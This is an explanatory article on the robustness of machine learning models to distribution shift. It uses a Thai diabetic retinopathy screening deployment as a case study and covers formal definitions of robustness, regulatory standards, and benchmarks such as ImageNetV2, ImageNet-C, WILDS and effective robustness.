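# Robustness of machine learning systems to unexpected conditions: what it means, how it is measured, and why no method secures it in general

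## What counts as an unexpected condition for a trained model

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when the conditions of its use differ from those in which developers built and tested it. Some difference is normal, because developers collect data in particular places over a limited period, and people then use the system elsewhere and later, on inputs that nobody has labelled in advance. Researchers describe these differences using probability distributions, which lets them ask exactly what has changed and whether a test could have revealed the problem beforehand.

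### Training, testing and deployment

Take a program that examines photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for diabetic retinopathy. This is damage to the retina's blood vessels that diabetes causes and that can end in blindness. The developers start with a collection of pairs: a photograph x and the label y that a specialist gave it, say "refer" or "do not refer". The model is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function L(f(x), y) assigns a penalty to each bad output, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the average penalty over the n training examples:

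R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, so ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). But the developers want a low true risk, the expected loss over all the cases the model might meet, nearly all of which they will never see.

A large model can memorise its training examples, so a low empirical risk is weak evidence of accuracy on new data. Developers set some of the data aside before training and score the trained model on this held-out test set. If the test photographs are independent draws from the same distribution as future photographs, the score is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on future photographs, with a margin of error that can be calculated. For example, a model that classifies 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly has a true accuracy within about two percentage points of 90%, at 95% confidence.

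The i.i.d. assumption (for "independent and identically distributed") is that every example, in training, testing and use, is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), explains that under this assumption, with enough examples, the empirical risk (the average loss on the training examples) approaches the true risk (the expected loss over the whole distribution). A model that minimises the empirical risk therefore comes close to minimising the true risk. Without the assumption, this guarantee does not hold.

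Training examples come from the training distribution, and the inputs the model receives in use, with their correct answers, come from the deployment distribution. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. A held-out test set is usually a random sample of the original collection, which makes it in-distribution (ID). Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). Testing a model on another thousand photographs from the same hospital reduces the sampling error, but not the uncertainty about how the model will perform at a different hospital.

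For much the same reason, a buyer cannot rank two products by accuracy figures from separate studies. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a journal for eye specialists, recommends comparing systems on the same set of images, because populations and cameras vary so much between studies. When researchers ran seven retinal screening algorithms on the same 311,604 images from two US Veterans Affairs centres, sensitivity (the share of ill patients that a test detects) ranged from 51% to 86%.

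### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write P(X) for how often each input occurs, P(Y) for how often each answer occurs, and P(Y|X) for the probability of each answer given the input. The joint distribution of inputs and answers factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The standard types of shift correspond to changes in one factor while its partner stays put.

Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, this happens when a clinic buys a camera that produces darker photographs or begins to screen older patients. The mix of photographs changes, but a specialist would still judge any given photograph the same way.

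Under **label shift**, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, suppose developers train a program that detects retinal disease at a specialist hospital where half the patients are ill, and a health service then uses it for community screening, where one patient in twenty is ill. Diseased retinas look the same in both settings but are less common in the second.

**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X). Suppose the health ministry lowers the threshold for referral to include mild damage. A photograph of mild damage that was correctly labelled "do not refer" last year should now be labelled "refer". Sharper pictures would not help, because the model learned the old threshold.

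Label shift is best distinguished from concept shift by whether the standard for a correct answer has changed or only the frequency of the answers. A change in P(Y|X) is not enough to tell them apart, because by Bayes' rule a change in how common a disease is also changes P(Y|X) for any ambiguous photograph. A faint spot, for example, is more likely to be harmless where few people are ill. Authors also use the terms differently. Tamang and colleagues, for instance, count the appearance of entirely new categories as concept shift.

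Label shift is the easiest of these to underrate, since the model can be working precisely as it did in the laboratory. Imagine a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the latter being the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears. Its precision is the share of flagged patients who really are ill. For 1,000 patients the counts are:

| | Half of the patients ill | 5% of the patients ill |
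|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 500 | 50 |
| Ill patients flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy patients | 500 | 950 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 | 95 |
| All flagged patients | 500 | 140 |
| Precision | 90% | 32% |

In general, if π is the proportion of patients who are ill,

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Nine in ten of the model's alarms are real at the hospital, but only about one in three are real in the community, even though the model has not changed. Overall accuracy is 90% in both settings, so a team that monitored only accuracy would not notice the shift. Negative results are more reliable in the community, where over 99% are correct, compared with 90% at the hospital. Whether the shift did any harm depends on which of these numbers a clinic relies on.

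Real settings tend to differ in several ways at once. MDedge, a medical news service, reported a comparison of retinal screening in primary care and in specialist eye clinics. Clinicians diagnosed more-than-mild retinopathy in 13% of the primary care patients and 24% of the specialist clinic patients, which looks like label shift. The inputs also differed, since 42.5% of the primary care photographs were unreadable, compared with 14.5% of those from the specialist clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialist clinics employed trained photographers. Because unreadable photographs may hide disease, the difference in diagnoses is not a reliable measure of how ill the two groups were.

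### Spurious features and shortcuts

Covariate shift would be harmless to a model that had learned the correct P(Y|X) for every possible input. Training cannot produce such a model, because many rules fit the training examples equally well but differ on other inputs. Some of these rules rely on a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but not under other conditions. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Tamang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model trained on pictures of dogs in front of grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. If grass and dogs always appear together in training, ERM does not favor rules based on the dog over rules based on the grass.

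Suppose that, in a medical dataset, 95% of the ill patients were photographed with camera A at a hospital, and 95% of the healthy ones with camera B at a health centre. A model that recognised only the camera, and labelled every camera A picture diseased and every camera B picture healthy, would score 95% on held-out data. At a community clinic that has only camera A and where 5% of patients are ill, the same model would label everyone diseased and be right 5% of the time. The held-out score would not have revealed this flaw, because the test pictures had the same link between camera and disease as the training pictures.

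### Foreseeable, rare and unlisted conditions

Distributions shift for many reasons. Tamang and colleagues mention biased collection, as when the makers of a handwriting dataset discard illegible characters that real writers still produce. They also mention changing environments, as when electricity demand shifts with the climate and the spread of renewable power. A model's own predictions can also alter the data it later receives. For someone testing a system before release, the cause of a change matters less than how much anyone knows about the change in advance.

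Some changes are foreseeable, such as a hospital replacing its scanner or a driving system trained in daylight having to work at night. Evaluators can test a model for such a change directly by collecting inputs under the new condition, having experts label them, and scoring the model on them. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras on the Performance* describes such a test, using photographs from Thailand's national screening programme taken with seven camera models, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. The result covers those seven models, and applying it to another camera requires a further assumption.

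Rare conditions are harder to test for, even when they are well known. Proliferative diabetic retinopathy, an advanced form of the disease in which fragile new vessels grow, appeared in 1,978 of 201,438 screening encounters, or about 1%, in a London evaluation described in Retinal Physician. The trial behind the first US clearance of an automated retinal screening system had 900 patients, so at the London rate it would have included about nine such cases. Even if a system caught all nine, its true miss rate could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Developers can look for more examples of a rare condition or simulate them, but a simulation relies on assumptions about what the condition looks like.

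Other unexpected conditions are ones that nobody has listed. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of a fox. Neither available answer is correct, and the classifier's accuracy on a test set of cats and dogs does not help predict what it will do. Nobody can test directly for an unlisted condition, because writing the test would put the condition on the list. Testers can invent strange inputs and see how a model handles them in general, but treating the result as evidence about the next surprise assumes that the surprise will resemble the invented inputs.

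These boundaries depend on what people know as well as on the world. A condition that researchers in a laboratory did not list may be routine for a nurse who works in it every day.

### A retinal screening system in Thai clinics

A field trial in Thailand is an early and well-documented example. Around 2020 the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of diabetic patients every year for diabetic retinopathy. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking pictures to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Replies usually took another week or two. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*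 (2020), Google had a system that identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result in under ten minutes.

Beede's team followed the system in eleven clinics for eight months, observing and interviewing the nurses who used it. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, had set it to refuse any image below a quality threshold. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that some clinics took the pictures with the ceiling lights on. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that blurs and dark areas can hide the anatomy needed for a definite result.

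This was covariate shift. Because of the quality threshold, the system mostly withheld an answer where it might otherwise have given a wrong one. That is a sensible way to fail, but the laboratory figure did not account for rejected images. If a system rejects a fifth of all images and reads 90% of the rest correctly, only 72 of every 100 photographs receive a correct reading.

Under the original protocol, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long journey. Nurses spent time retaking images, and were annoyed when the eye in a rejected image looked healthy to them. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried that an on-the-spot referral would cause hardship, NZ Optics reported. The internet connection added delays unrelated to the model's training: each image took 60 to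 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been waiting since six in the morning, but the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

Poor photographs were already a known problem. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt to reproduce an earlier retinal algorithm's results, cites an estimate that only 75% of the images in one widely used public collection were good enough to grade, and shows others that were out of focus or badly exposed. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the failures came from too little understanding of how the clinics worked, and that nurses and patients could have prevented the oversights if developers had involved them earlier. The argument is persuasive for lighting and workload, which nurses could have described. But Okolo also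 acknowledges that the researchers did fieldwork before the system was installed, so fieldwork evidently can miss conditions that will matter.

During the study, the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside patients' records, instead of patients being referred automatically. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, with 7,651 patients in the analysis. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, against 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, with nearly equal specificity (95.4% and 95.5%). Its precision was 79.2%, but at the same sensitivity and specificity this would fall to about 51% in a population where one patient in twenty had sight-threatening disease.

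The model could read retinas well in ordinary clinics when it accepted the image. Retinal Physician puts the share of images rejected in that study at 8% to 39%. In a commentary on the results, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) observed that the problems with operators, cameras and slow connections still had no validated solutions. The system nonetheless went into wider use, and by October 2024 Google reported that it had been used in more than 600,000 screenings.

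## What robustness means

Whether the Thai screening system was robust depends on what was supposed to stay the same when it left the laboratory: its accuracy on the photographs it accepted, or the share of patients who got a result. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, point out that in everyday speech "robust" describes a single thing. We call a coffee machine robust if it keeps working in all sorts of situations, without listing them. They argue that for a trained model we have to list the situations.

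### A definition in four parts

Their definition has four elements. The **robustness target** is what must stay stable, such as accuracy. The **modifier** is what varies, such as the scanner. The **domain** is the range over which the modifier varies, for instance five named scanners, and the **tolerance** is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no intervention within the domain changes the target by more than the tolerance:

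d(T, T|do(M)=m) ≤ α for every m in the domain

Here T is the target, M the modifier, α the tolerance, and d a measure of the distance between two values of the target. The notation do(M)=m, from the mathematics of causality, means that someone sets M to the value m rather than selecting cases where M happened to equal m. Suppose one scanner is in a hospital that treats unusually complicated patients. The model might do badly on that scanner's photographs because of the patients, but a simple comparison between scanners would attribute the poor performance to the scanner. Photographing the same patients on every scanner would separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of the patients. Freiesleben and Grote add that a model can count as robust without anyone intervening, as long as the target would stay stable if someone did.

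Suppose a retinal model is 92% accurate under the original conditions, and a buyer will tolerate a change of 3 percentage points. On five scanners its accuracy is 91%, 90%, 92%, 89.5% and 84%, so the distances are 1, 2, 0, 2.5 and 8 points. The model is robust over the first four scanners but not over all five. No one could test a claim in a brochure that the model is "robust to different scanners", because the claim doesn't specify the domain.

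Even reaching a verdict on the fourth scanner takes a lot of data. With 1,000 test photographs, the true figure could easily be below the limit of 89%, and reducing the margin of error to half a percentage point would take about 14,000 photographs.

Whether a model counts as robust can depend on the target. The screening test that moved from a hospital to the community kept its accuracy but lost most of its precision. It is therefore perfectly robust to that change when the target is accuracy, but its loss of precision exceeds any tolerance a clinic would accept. Freiesleben and Grote also consider two targets that are not measures of performance: a model's individual predictions and the explanations that software gives for them. The aim that a system pursues could also be a target. The tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less change in a model that supports clinical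 decisions than in one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

### Average-case, worst-case and probabilistic robustness

The formula sets a worst-case standard, so a model that fails under even one condition in the domain is not robust. Researchers often report an average instead. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes a score that divides a model's accuracy under a change by its accuracy on clean data, then averages the result over a set of changes. Across the five scanners, the model's mean accuracy is 89.3% and its score is 0.97. The average drop of 2.7 points is within the tolerance, so the model passes an average-case test even though it fails the worst-case one.

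Another average-case measure is the mean corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced for damaged images. It covers many kinds of damage at five levels of severity and expresses a model's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline.

A probabilistic version requires the target to stay within the tolerance with at least some stated probability:

P(d(T, T|do(M)=m) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

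where m is now a random draw from the conditions of use and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If each of the five scanners takes a fifth of the photographs, the probability is 80%. If the fifth scanner takes only 2% of them, it is 98%, and the model would meet a 95% requirement even though it is no better on that scanner than before.

A ministry estimating missed cases across a whole country can reasonably use the average, but a patient whose only clinic has the fifth scanner gets 84%, however rare that scanner is elsewhere. The probabilistic version also needs probabilities, and Freiesleben and Grote doubt that anyone can usually supply them for future deployment distributions. The worst-case version doesn't need probabilities, but its result depends entirely on which conditions are listed. Adding one exotic condition can change a model's classification from robust to fragile, and a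 list of every possible condition would be useless because there is always some deployment distribution that lowers performance.

### Cases that strain the definition

A program that labels every photograph "do not refer" never changes its predictions, so it is robust to everything when predictions are the target. Using accuracy as the target does not reliably rule the program out either, since it is right 95% of the time in every clinic where one patient in twenty is ill. Freiesleben and Grote reply that analyzing robustness is only meaningful once a model performs well enough under its training conditions. This requirement is sensible, but the formula does not contain it, so an evaluator has to add a minimum level of performance, such as a sensitivity of at least 85%.

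The problem also appears in real benchmark results. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined published tests of agents, which are programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards. In tasks with a simulated robot hand, a method named VRL3 succeeded about 90% of the time in training, but 0% of the time after either a mild or a drastic change of colours. Its performance would look perfectly stable if only the mild and drastic conditions were compared, but Wibowo and colleagues classify it as persistent poor performance, not robustness.

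A system that declines every unfamiliar input is harder to judge. It may stay just as accurate on the inputs it accepts while accepting far fewer of them, so whether it counts as robust depends on whether the target is accuracy on accepted inputs or the share of all inputs that get a correct answer. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, leans towards counting a safe refusal as a success. Recital 75 gives as an example of a robustness measure a mechanism that lets a system "safely interrupt its operation" outside predetermined boundaries. That suits a machine that can stop without harm, but in the Thai clinics a refusal could cost a patient a day's wages, so an evaluator there would want to report both figures.

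A model can also perform better when conditions change. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA scored about 90 in training and 98 under mildly changed weather. An ordinary distance is symmetric, so an 8-point gain counts the same as an 8-point loss, and with a tolerance of 5 points the improved model is not robust. Ben Braiek and Khomh avoid this by counting only degradation. In the notation above, d becomes the loss in performance, set to zero when performance rises. This is the better choice when the target is accuracy, but it makes no sense when the target is a prediction or an explanation, because a change in either is not in itself better or worse.

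### Accuracy, generalisation, extrapolation and uncertainty

Accuracy is a level, and robustness concerns a difference between levels. A model that drops from 80% to 79% is more robust than one that drops from 95% to 90%, and yet the second model is better under both conditions. (Effective robustness, a measure that compares a model's OOD accuracy with what its ID accuracy would predict, is an attempt to deal with this.)

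Generalisation in the classical sense means low error on new in-distribution data, which Freiesleben and Grote treat as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They object that "out-of-distribution generalisation", a term some researchers use and which sounds synonymous with robustness, does not specify which distribution the model should generalise to or how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

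Extrapolation means predicting outside the region that the training data cover. If a model has seen values of x between 0 and 5, predicting at x = 3 is interpolation and predicting at x = 10 is extrapolation. The boundary is much less clear for images, because researchers disagree about how to define the covered region when each point has thousands of dimensions. Extrapolation also assumes that the relation between inputs and answers, P(Y|X), stays the same, whereas robustness includes cases where it changes. Under label shift, for example, precision can fall even when every input lies within the covered region.

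The concept closest to robustness is uncertainty. To estimate uncertainty, a statistician weights possible conditions by their likelihood and reports the resulting spread. Robustness is a yes-or-no property, judged over a fixed set of conditions regardless of how likely each one is. A disastrous but improbable condition may therefore hardly change an uncertainty estimate, yet the model is not robust if that condition is in the set. Freiesleben and Grote find uncertainty estimates more useful for single predictions, where a doctor can disregard a low-confidence answer, and robustness more useful for judging the model as a whole.

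### When an opponent chooses the input

Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that someone has designed to make the model fail. The change to an input can be too small for a person to see. Freiesleben and Grote cite noise that made a model classify moles as malignant tumours with high confidence. The change can also be visible, as when someone puts on sunglasses to defeat a face detector.

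The four-part definition covers such attacks, with the permitted alterations of the input as the domain. Unlike an accidental condition, an attack comes from someone looking for an input that causes an error. Suppose that one in a billion of the tiny alterations to a photograph would cause an error. A dirty lens would almost never produce such an alteration, and the model's average performance under random noise would look excellent. An attacker would search for one, so the worst case is what occurs. The attacker may not need to see inside the model, because attacks designed against one model often work on another.

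People can also change their inputs without wanting the model to fail in general. For example, loan applicants may make small financial transactions to raise their credit scores. Freiesleben and Grote classify this as a shift caused by the model, since the applicants are responding to its predictions.

A model's good results under natural changes are little evidence of how it will handle attacks, and vice versa. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of medical image classifiers built on the same general kind of neural network. One team tested a kidney cancer model against six types of attack, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured robustness as the change in the same performance statistic, but neither result shows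 how that team's model would perform under the other team's conditions.

### Official definitions

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness as an AI system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". A note extends this to hardware failure. No system meets this definition if it is read literally. The document's testing procedure is more practical and begins with evaluators stating their robustness goals and choosing metrics.

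ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft for a later part of the series, keeps the sentence about any circumstances but requires developers to specify the perturbations, describe the domain of use, and justify their thresholds. It also distinguishes robustness to rare conditions inside the intended domain from robustness to conditions outside it. For a system meant to recognise German as spoken in Germany, background noise is a rare condition inside the domain, while Austrian German is outside it.

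The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a milder definition of "robustness or generalizability": a system maintains its performance under "a variety of circumstances". By defining the two terms together, it merges ideas that Freiesleben and Grote keep separate.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many in healthcare, education and employment, to be robust, but does not define robustness. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The article covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but does not require the same for robustness.

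| | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 2021 definition | "Performance", metric open | Anything | Unlimited | Open |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 draft | Developer specifies | Developer specifies | Developer specifies | Developer sets and justifies |
| NIST framework | "Performance", metric open | Open | "A variety", otherwise open | Open |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Consistent performance, metric open | Errors, faults, inconsistencies | Open | "Appropriate", otherwise open |

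Some of this vagueness is deliberate, because one law has to cover exam grading as well as tumour detection, and no single number would suit both. The Act leaves the details to technical standards. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general-purpose standards can supply them, and propose a separate list of relevant changes for each field of use. The planned European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in development when AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, wrote its guidance for companies. Until such standards specify the details, two providers can test for different things and both describe their products as robust.

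### Naming the change in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning offers more places for a change to occur than image classification does, because the agent's actions affect what it meets next. Wibowo and colleagues start from a single step of interaction. The world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ and yields a reward r. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

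p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o|s) × p(a|s, o) × p(s′|s, a) × p(r|s, a, s′)

A shift can begin in any of five components: the starting situation, the sensors, the machinery that turns the learned policy into actions (for example, when engineers round the policy's numbers to fit a cheaper chip), the way the world responds, or the rule for rewards. The change may come between training and use, during continued learning, or both. That makes fifteen combinations of component and timing, without counting different sizes of change or changes to two components together. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that evidence from one specified shift does not establish robustness to untested combinations.

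Their evidence supports this. In the robot-hand tasks, the method PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time after a drastic change of colours, compared with 32% for another method, SGQN. After a drastic change of camera view, SGQN did better, succeeding 51% of the time compared with 16% for PIE-G. Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiments in a simple grid world, where they tested three learning algorithms on a change in each component in turn. No algorithm adapted best to all five changes, although several of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

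Such results show that robustness can fail to carry over, but not how often this happens. Naming the component that changes is also not enough to specify what a system is robust to. SVEA, the driving method that improved in mildly changed weather, scored 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts, although the taxonomy assigns both changes to the starting situation. In the four-part definition, the component identifies the modifier, but the domain must still be specified.

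For agents that keep learning, robustness also depends on when it is measured, which the four elements do not cover. In the grid world, one algorithm reached its goal in 95.8% of attempts before the obstacles began to move. Its success rate then fell to 66.0% and recovered to 91.2% by the end of the experiment. If a drop of up to 5 percentage points is tolerated, the algorithm fails when its success rate is lowest but passes at the end.

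## Measuring the gap between benchmark scores and performance on new data

Researchers have long tested image classifiers on OOD data. Many of these tests start from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and a separate set of 50,000 for testing.

### Four ways to build a shifted test

The mildest test is to collect the benchmark a second time. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original images. The photographs were uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers checked the labels under the original instructions. If the copy had been perfect, old and new scores would have matched to within about one percentage point, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The model with the best original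 score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Sampling error could not explain a drop of that size. Nor did the results suggest that researchers had inflated the old scores by adjusting their models against the same test photographs for almost a decade. If they had, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy. Newer, more accurate models instead tended to lose less, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. An unintended difference in the photographs had therefore lowered accuracy by more than ten points, despite a careful attempt to copy the original test.

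A cheaper method is to damage the photographs one already has. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used software to apply 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. The original labels still apply, so nobody has to label anything, and the modifier and domain are completely specified. A model f has this corruption error for corruption c:

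CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

Here E(f, c, s) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an older baseline network, keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage.

ResNet-50, a widely used network of the time, scored 76.7, so on damaged photographs it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. On clean photographs it made only 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

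Relative CE(f, c) = [sum over s of (E(f, c, s) − E_clean(f))] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

They found almost no progress on this measure between AlexNet and ResNet. The newer networks made fewer errors on damaged photographs mainly because they made fewer errors on all photographs.

Software can blur a photograph of a chair but cannot easily show the chair from behind, so testing a model on unusual viewpoints requires someone to control the scene being photographed. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs that people took from such viewpoints, so that a model cannot rely on objects appearing in their usual pose. A model trained on ImageNet can be scored on only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories, because the rest do not occur in ImageNet.

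The last method is to hold out real hospitals, places or years. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in this way with experts from the fields concerned. Each example belongs to a domain d, such as a hospital or a camera, and the training distribution is a weighted mixture of domains:

P_train = sum over d of q_d × P_d

The test data contain domains in different proportions from the training data. Some of the datasets test models on domains that were absent from training. For example, a model learns to find tumours in tissue from several hospitals and is then tested on tissue from another. In other datasets the domains stay the same but their proportions change, and Koh and colleagues usually report the result for the domain where the model does worst. One model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those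 from Africa.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which models trained in the ordinary way lose a lot of accuracy, because a benchmark without a drop would not help researchers develop better methods. They also found several realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of location in object recognition for self-driving cars. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can greatly reduce accuracy, but it does not show how often this happens.

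### Comparing models that start from different accuracies

On ImageNetV2, AlexNet lost 12.5 points and PNASNet, the most accurate model on the original test, lost 10.7. It is tempting to call PNASNet more robust. But the models in the study lay close to a single line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

This line predicts a score of 71.8% on the new photographs for PNASNet, based on its original score of 82.9%. The measured score was 72.2%, so PNASNet's smaller loss was what one would expect of any model that accurate.

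*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure that allows for this, called **effective robustness**. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, write it as

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_in and acc_out are the model's accuracies on the ID and OOD tests, and β is the OOD accuracy one would expect from the ID accuracy. To find β, researchers run a large set of ordinary models on both tests and fit a line.

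A line through the raw percentages breaks down at the ends. The one that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, predicts a new accuracy of minus 5% for a model with an original accuracy of 40%. Researchers therefore convert each accuracy a to a logit before fitting:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

This is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It can be any real number, so a prediction on this scale always converts back to an accuracy between 0% and 100%.

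Suppose that for some new hospital the fitted line is

logit(OOD) = 0.9 × logit(ID) − 0.6

For a model with 90% ID accuracy, the logit of that accuracy is 2.20. The line gives an expected OOD logit of 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.6 = 1.38, or odds of about four to one, so the expected OOD accuracy is about 80%. If the model scores 84%, it has about 4 points of effective robustness. The table compares this model (A) with two others.

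| Model | ID accuracy | Expected OOD accuracy | Measured OOD accuracy | Raw drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 79.9% | 84% | 6 points | +4.1 points |
| B | 97% | 92.6% | 91% | 6 points | −1.6 points |
| C | 70% | 54.1% | 54% | 16 points | −0.1 points |

Models A and B lose the same number of points, but A does better than its in-distribution (ID) accuracy would predict and B does worse. C's loss is large but typical for a model with 70% ID accuracy.

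The hospital still has reason to prefer B, because B is right more often there and patients benefit from accuracy, whatever its source. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method does more than improve the model in general.

Few models have had much effective robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* covers 204 ImageNet models in 213 test settings. Robustness to artificially corrupted images predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best, and training on more varied data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. Andreassen and colleagues describe models with more than one point of effective robustness as extremely rare, and most of the known exceptions were pre-trained on much larger datasets.

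The result also depends on the OOD test. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, one large model had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2 but still had some on ObjectNet. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for ID performance when examining whether different OOD tests of language models agree.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness assumes that ordinary models fall on a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. Some were modern neural networks, and others used much older techniques such as nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. For each shift, Miller and colleagues plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, on a scale very similar to the logit, and calculated R², the share of variation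 in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a re-collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects to new lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
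| Wildlife cameras to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Most of these fits are very tight. Changing the size of a CIFAR-10 model, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it only along the line. For shifts like these, a developer can expect improvements in ID accuracy to raise OOD accuracy too.

Miller and colleagues also report cases where in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicted accuracy on new data less reliably. On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in WILDS, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, where random guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. For CIFAR-10 images with independent random noise added to each pixel value, R² was only 0.44. The trend was also less regular in one version of the wildlife task that split the data differently.

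They offer a simple mathematical model that helps to explain both the lines and the exceptions. Picture two classes as clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier adds up the coordinates of a point using a list of weights θ and picks a class by the sign of the total. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Now let a shift multiply the centre μ by α and the spread by γ, and also push μ a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new values gives

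Φ⁻¹(acc_out) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(acc_in) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second term varies between classifiers, but in a very high-dimensional space a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given θ, so θ·Δ, and therefore the whole term, is close to zero. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, every classifier with 95% ID accuracy has about 87.5% OOD accuracy.

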